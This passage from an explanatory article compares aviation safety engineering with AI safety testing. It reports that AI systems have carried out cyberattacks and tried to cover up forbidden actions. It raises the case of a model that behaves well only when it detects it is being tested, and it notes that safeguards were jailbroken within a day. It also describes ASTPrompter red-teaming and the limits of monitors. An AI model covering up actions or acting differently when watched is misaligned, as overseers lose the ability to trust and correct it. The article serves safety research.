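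Partial methods are still useful. Anthropic's production monitors now build on tools that translate a model's internal activity into text, although the team doesn't consider them reliable enough to be a primary defense. Lindsey argues that such monitors are needed because Claude and other AI systems have carried out cyberattacks on real people and systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions. Newer models can also solve more problems without writing down their reasoning, so people can learn less from reading it. Gaps in an engineer's list of requirements don't fully explain the attacks and attempted cover-ups, though these incidents don't establish that a model has stable goals of its own.

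### Testing language models at Stanford

In the HAI interview, Kochenderfer said that validating language models is a major focus of the lab's research. These models encode a great deal of common sense, which could make them useful in household robots or as assistants to pilots. But they can also produce made-up facts or harmful information.

One of the lab's projects, *ASTPrompter* (Hardy, Liu and colleagues, including Kochenderfer, 2024), applies adaptive stress testing to text. One language model learns to write prompts that lead another to produce toxic text. Earlier methods often found near-nonsense that no ordinary user would type, so the researchers also rewarded prompts to which the target model assigned a high probability, much as the aircraft version rewards likely disturbances. In tests on GPT-2 and a larger version of it, the method found prompts that were both likely and effective.

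The comparison with aircraft is imperfect in two ways. The aircraft probabilities came from radar data, but a language model's estimate of a prompt's likelihood may not match what people actually type. Failure is also less clearly defined here than in the case of a near mid-air collision. ASTPrompter uses an automatic toxicity score, so the search can exploit the scorer's mistakes. GPT-2 is also very old and weak by 2026 standards, so the results show that the method can work but not how often current chatbots fail.

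Kochenderfer's group has also examined the benchmarks that developers use to compare AI models. In *BetterBench*, Reuel, Hardy and colleagues (2024) assessed 24 of them against 46 criteria for design, implementation, documentation and maintenance. Quality varied widely. Most did not report whether differences in scores were statistically significant, and most had results that were hard to repeat.

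If two chatbots answer 90% and 93% of the questions on a 200-question safety benchmark acceptably, their scores differ by six questions. The standard error of each score is about 2 percentage points, so chance alone could easily explain the difference. A developer would have little evidence that the second chatbot is safer.

In September 2026, Stanford HAI highlighted newer Stanford research that found benchmarks often fail to measure what they are supposed to. Better statistics would not fix such a benchmark, which is like a system that passes verification but fails validation.

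### Which engineering habits carry over

Searching for likely failures, stating assumptions and having outsiders check the results are as useful for a chatbot as for an aircraft. Other safety engineering practices depend on conditions that language models may not meet.

A long series of safe test runs is evidence of a low failure rate only if the tests resemble real use. An ACAS Xu network gives the same scores for the same five inputs, whether they come from a simulator or a real aircraft, but a language model's input can contain clues that the model is being tested. A model that behaved well whenever it detected such clues could pass any number of tests and still be dangerous in use. Dalrymple and colleagues cite this possibility as a reason not to rely on testing alone.

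Unlike random gusts of wind, some users also deliberately look for ways to make a system fail. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT's model for months before its release, but people found ways around its safeguards within a day. An attacker needs only one prompt that works and can then share it with others, so the average failure rate on ordinary prompts is a poor guide to how well the safeguards will withstand attacks.

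Redundancy is another practice that needs care. If two detectors each miss one danger in 1,000, and their errors are independent, together they miss one in a million. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest this approach for a car's sensors and for groups of models that look for malicious inputs. Although a camera and a radar often fail for different reasons, two language models trained on much of the same text may not. If the second model misses half of the dangers that the first one misses, the pair will miss one in 2,000, only half as many as one model would miss alone.

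Gradual deployment also applies to AI alignment if the developer can withdraw the system. Waymo can stop its cars in a city while engineers investigate a crash. A company that runs a chatbot on its own servers can similarly suspend access, but a developer that has published a model's weights cannot recall copies that others have downloaded.

Runtime monitors need a safe fallback as well as a reliable alarm. The taxiing aircraft can brake, but a car on a highway cannot simply switch off, so Dalrymple and colleagues call for a backup controller that can bring it to a safe state. An AI agent that stopped halfway through moving a hospital's patient records to a new system could leave doctors without the information they need. The engineers would have to define a safe state in advance, which means writing another specification.
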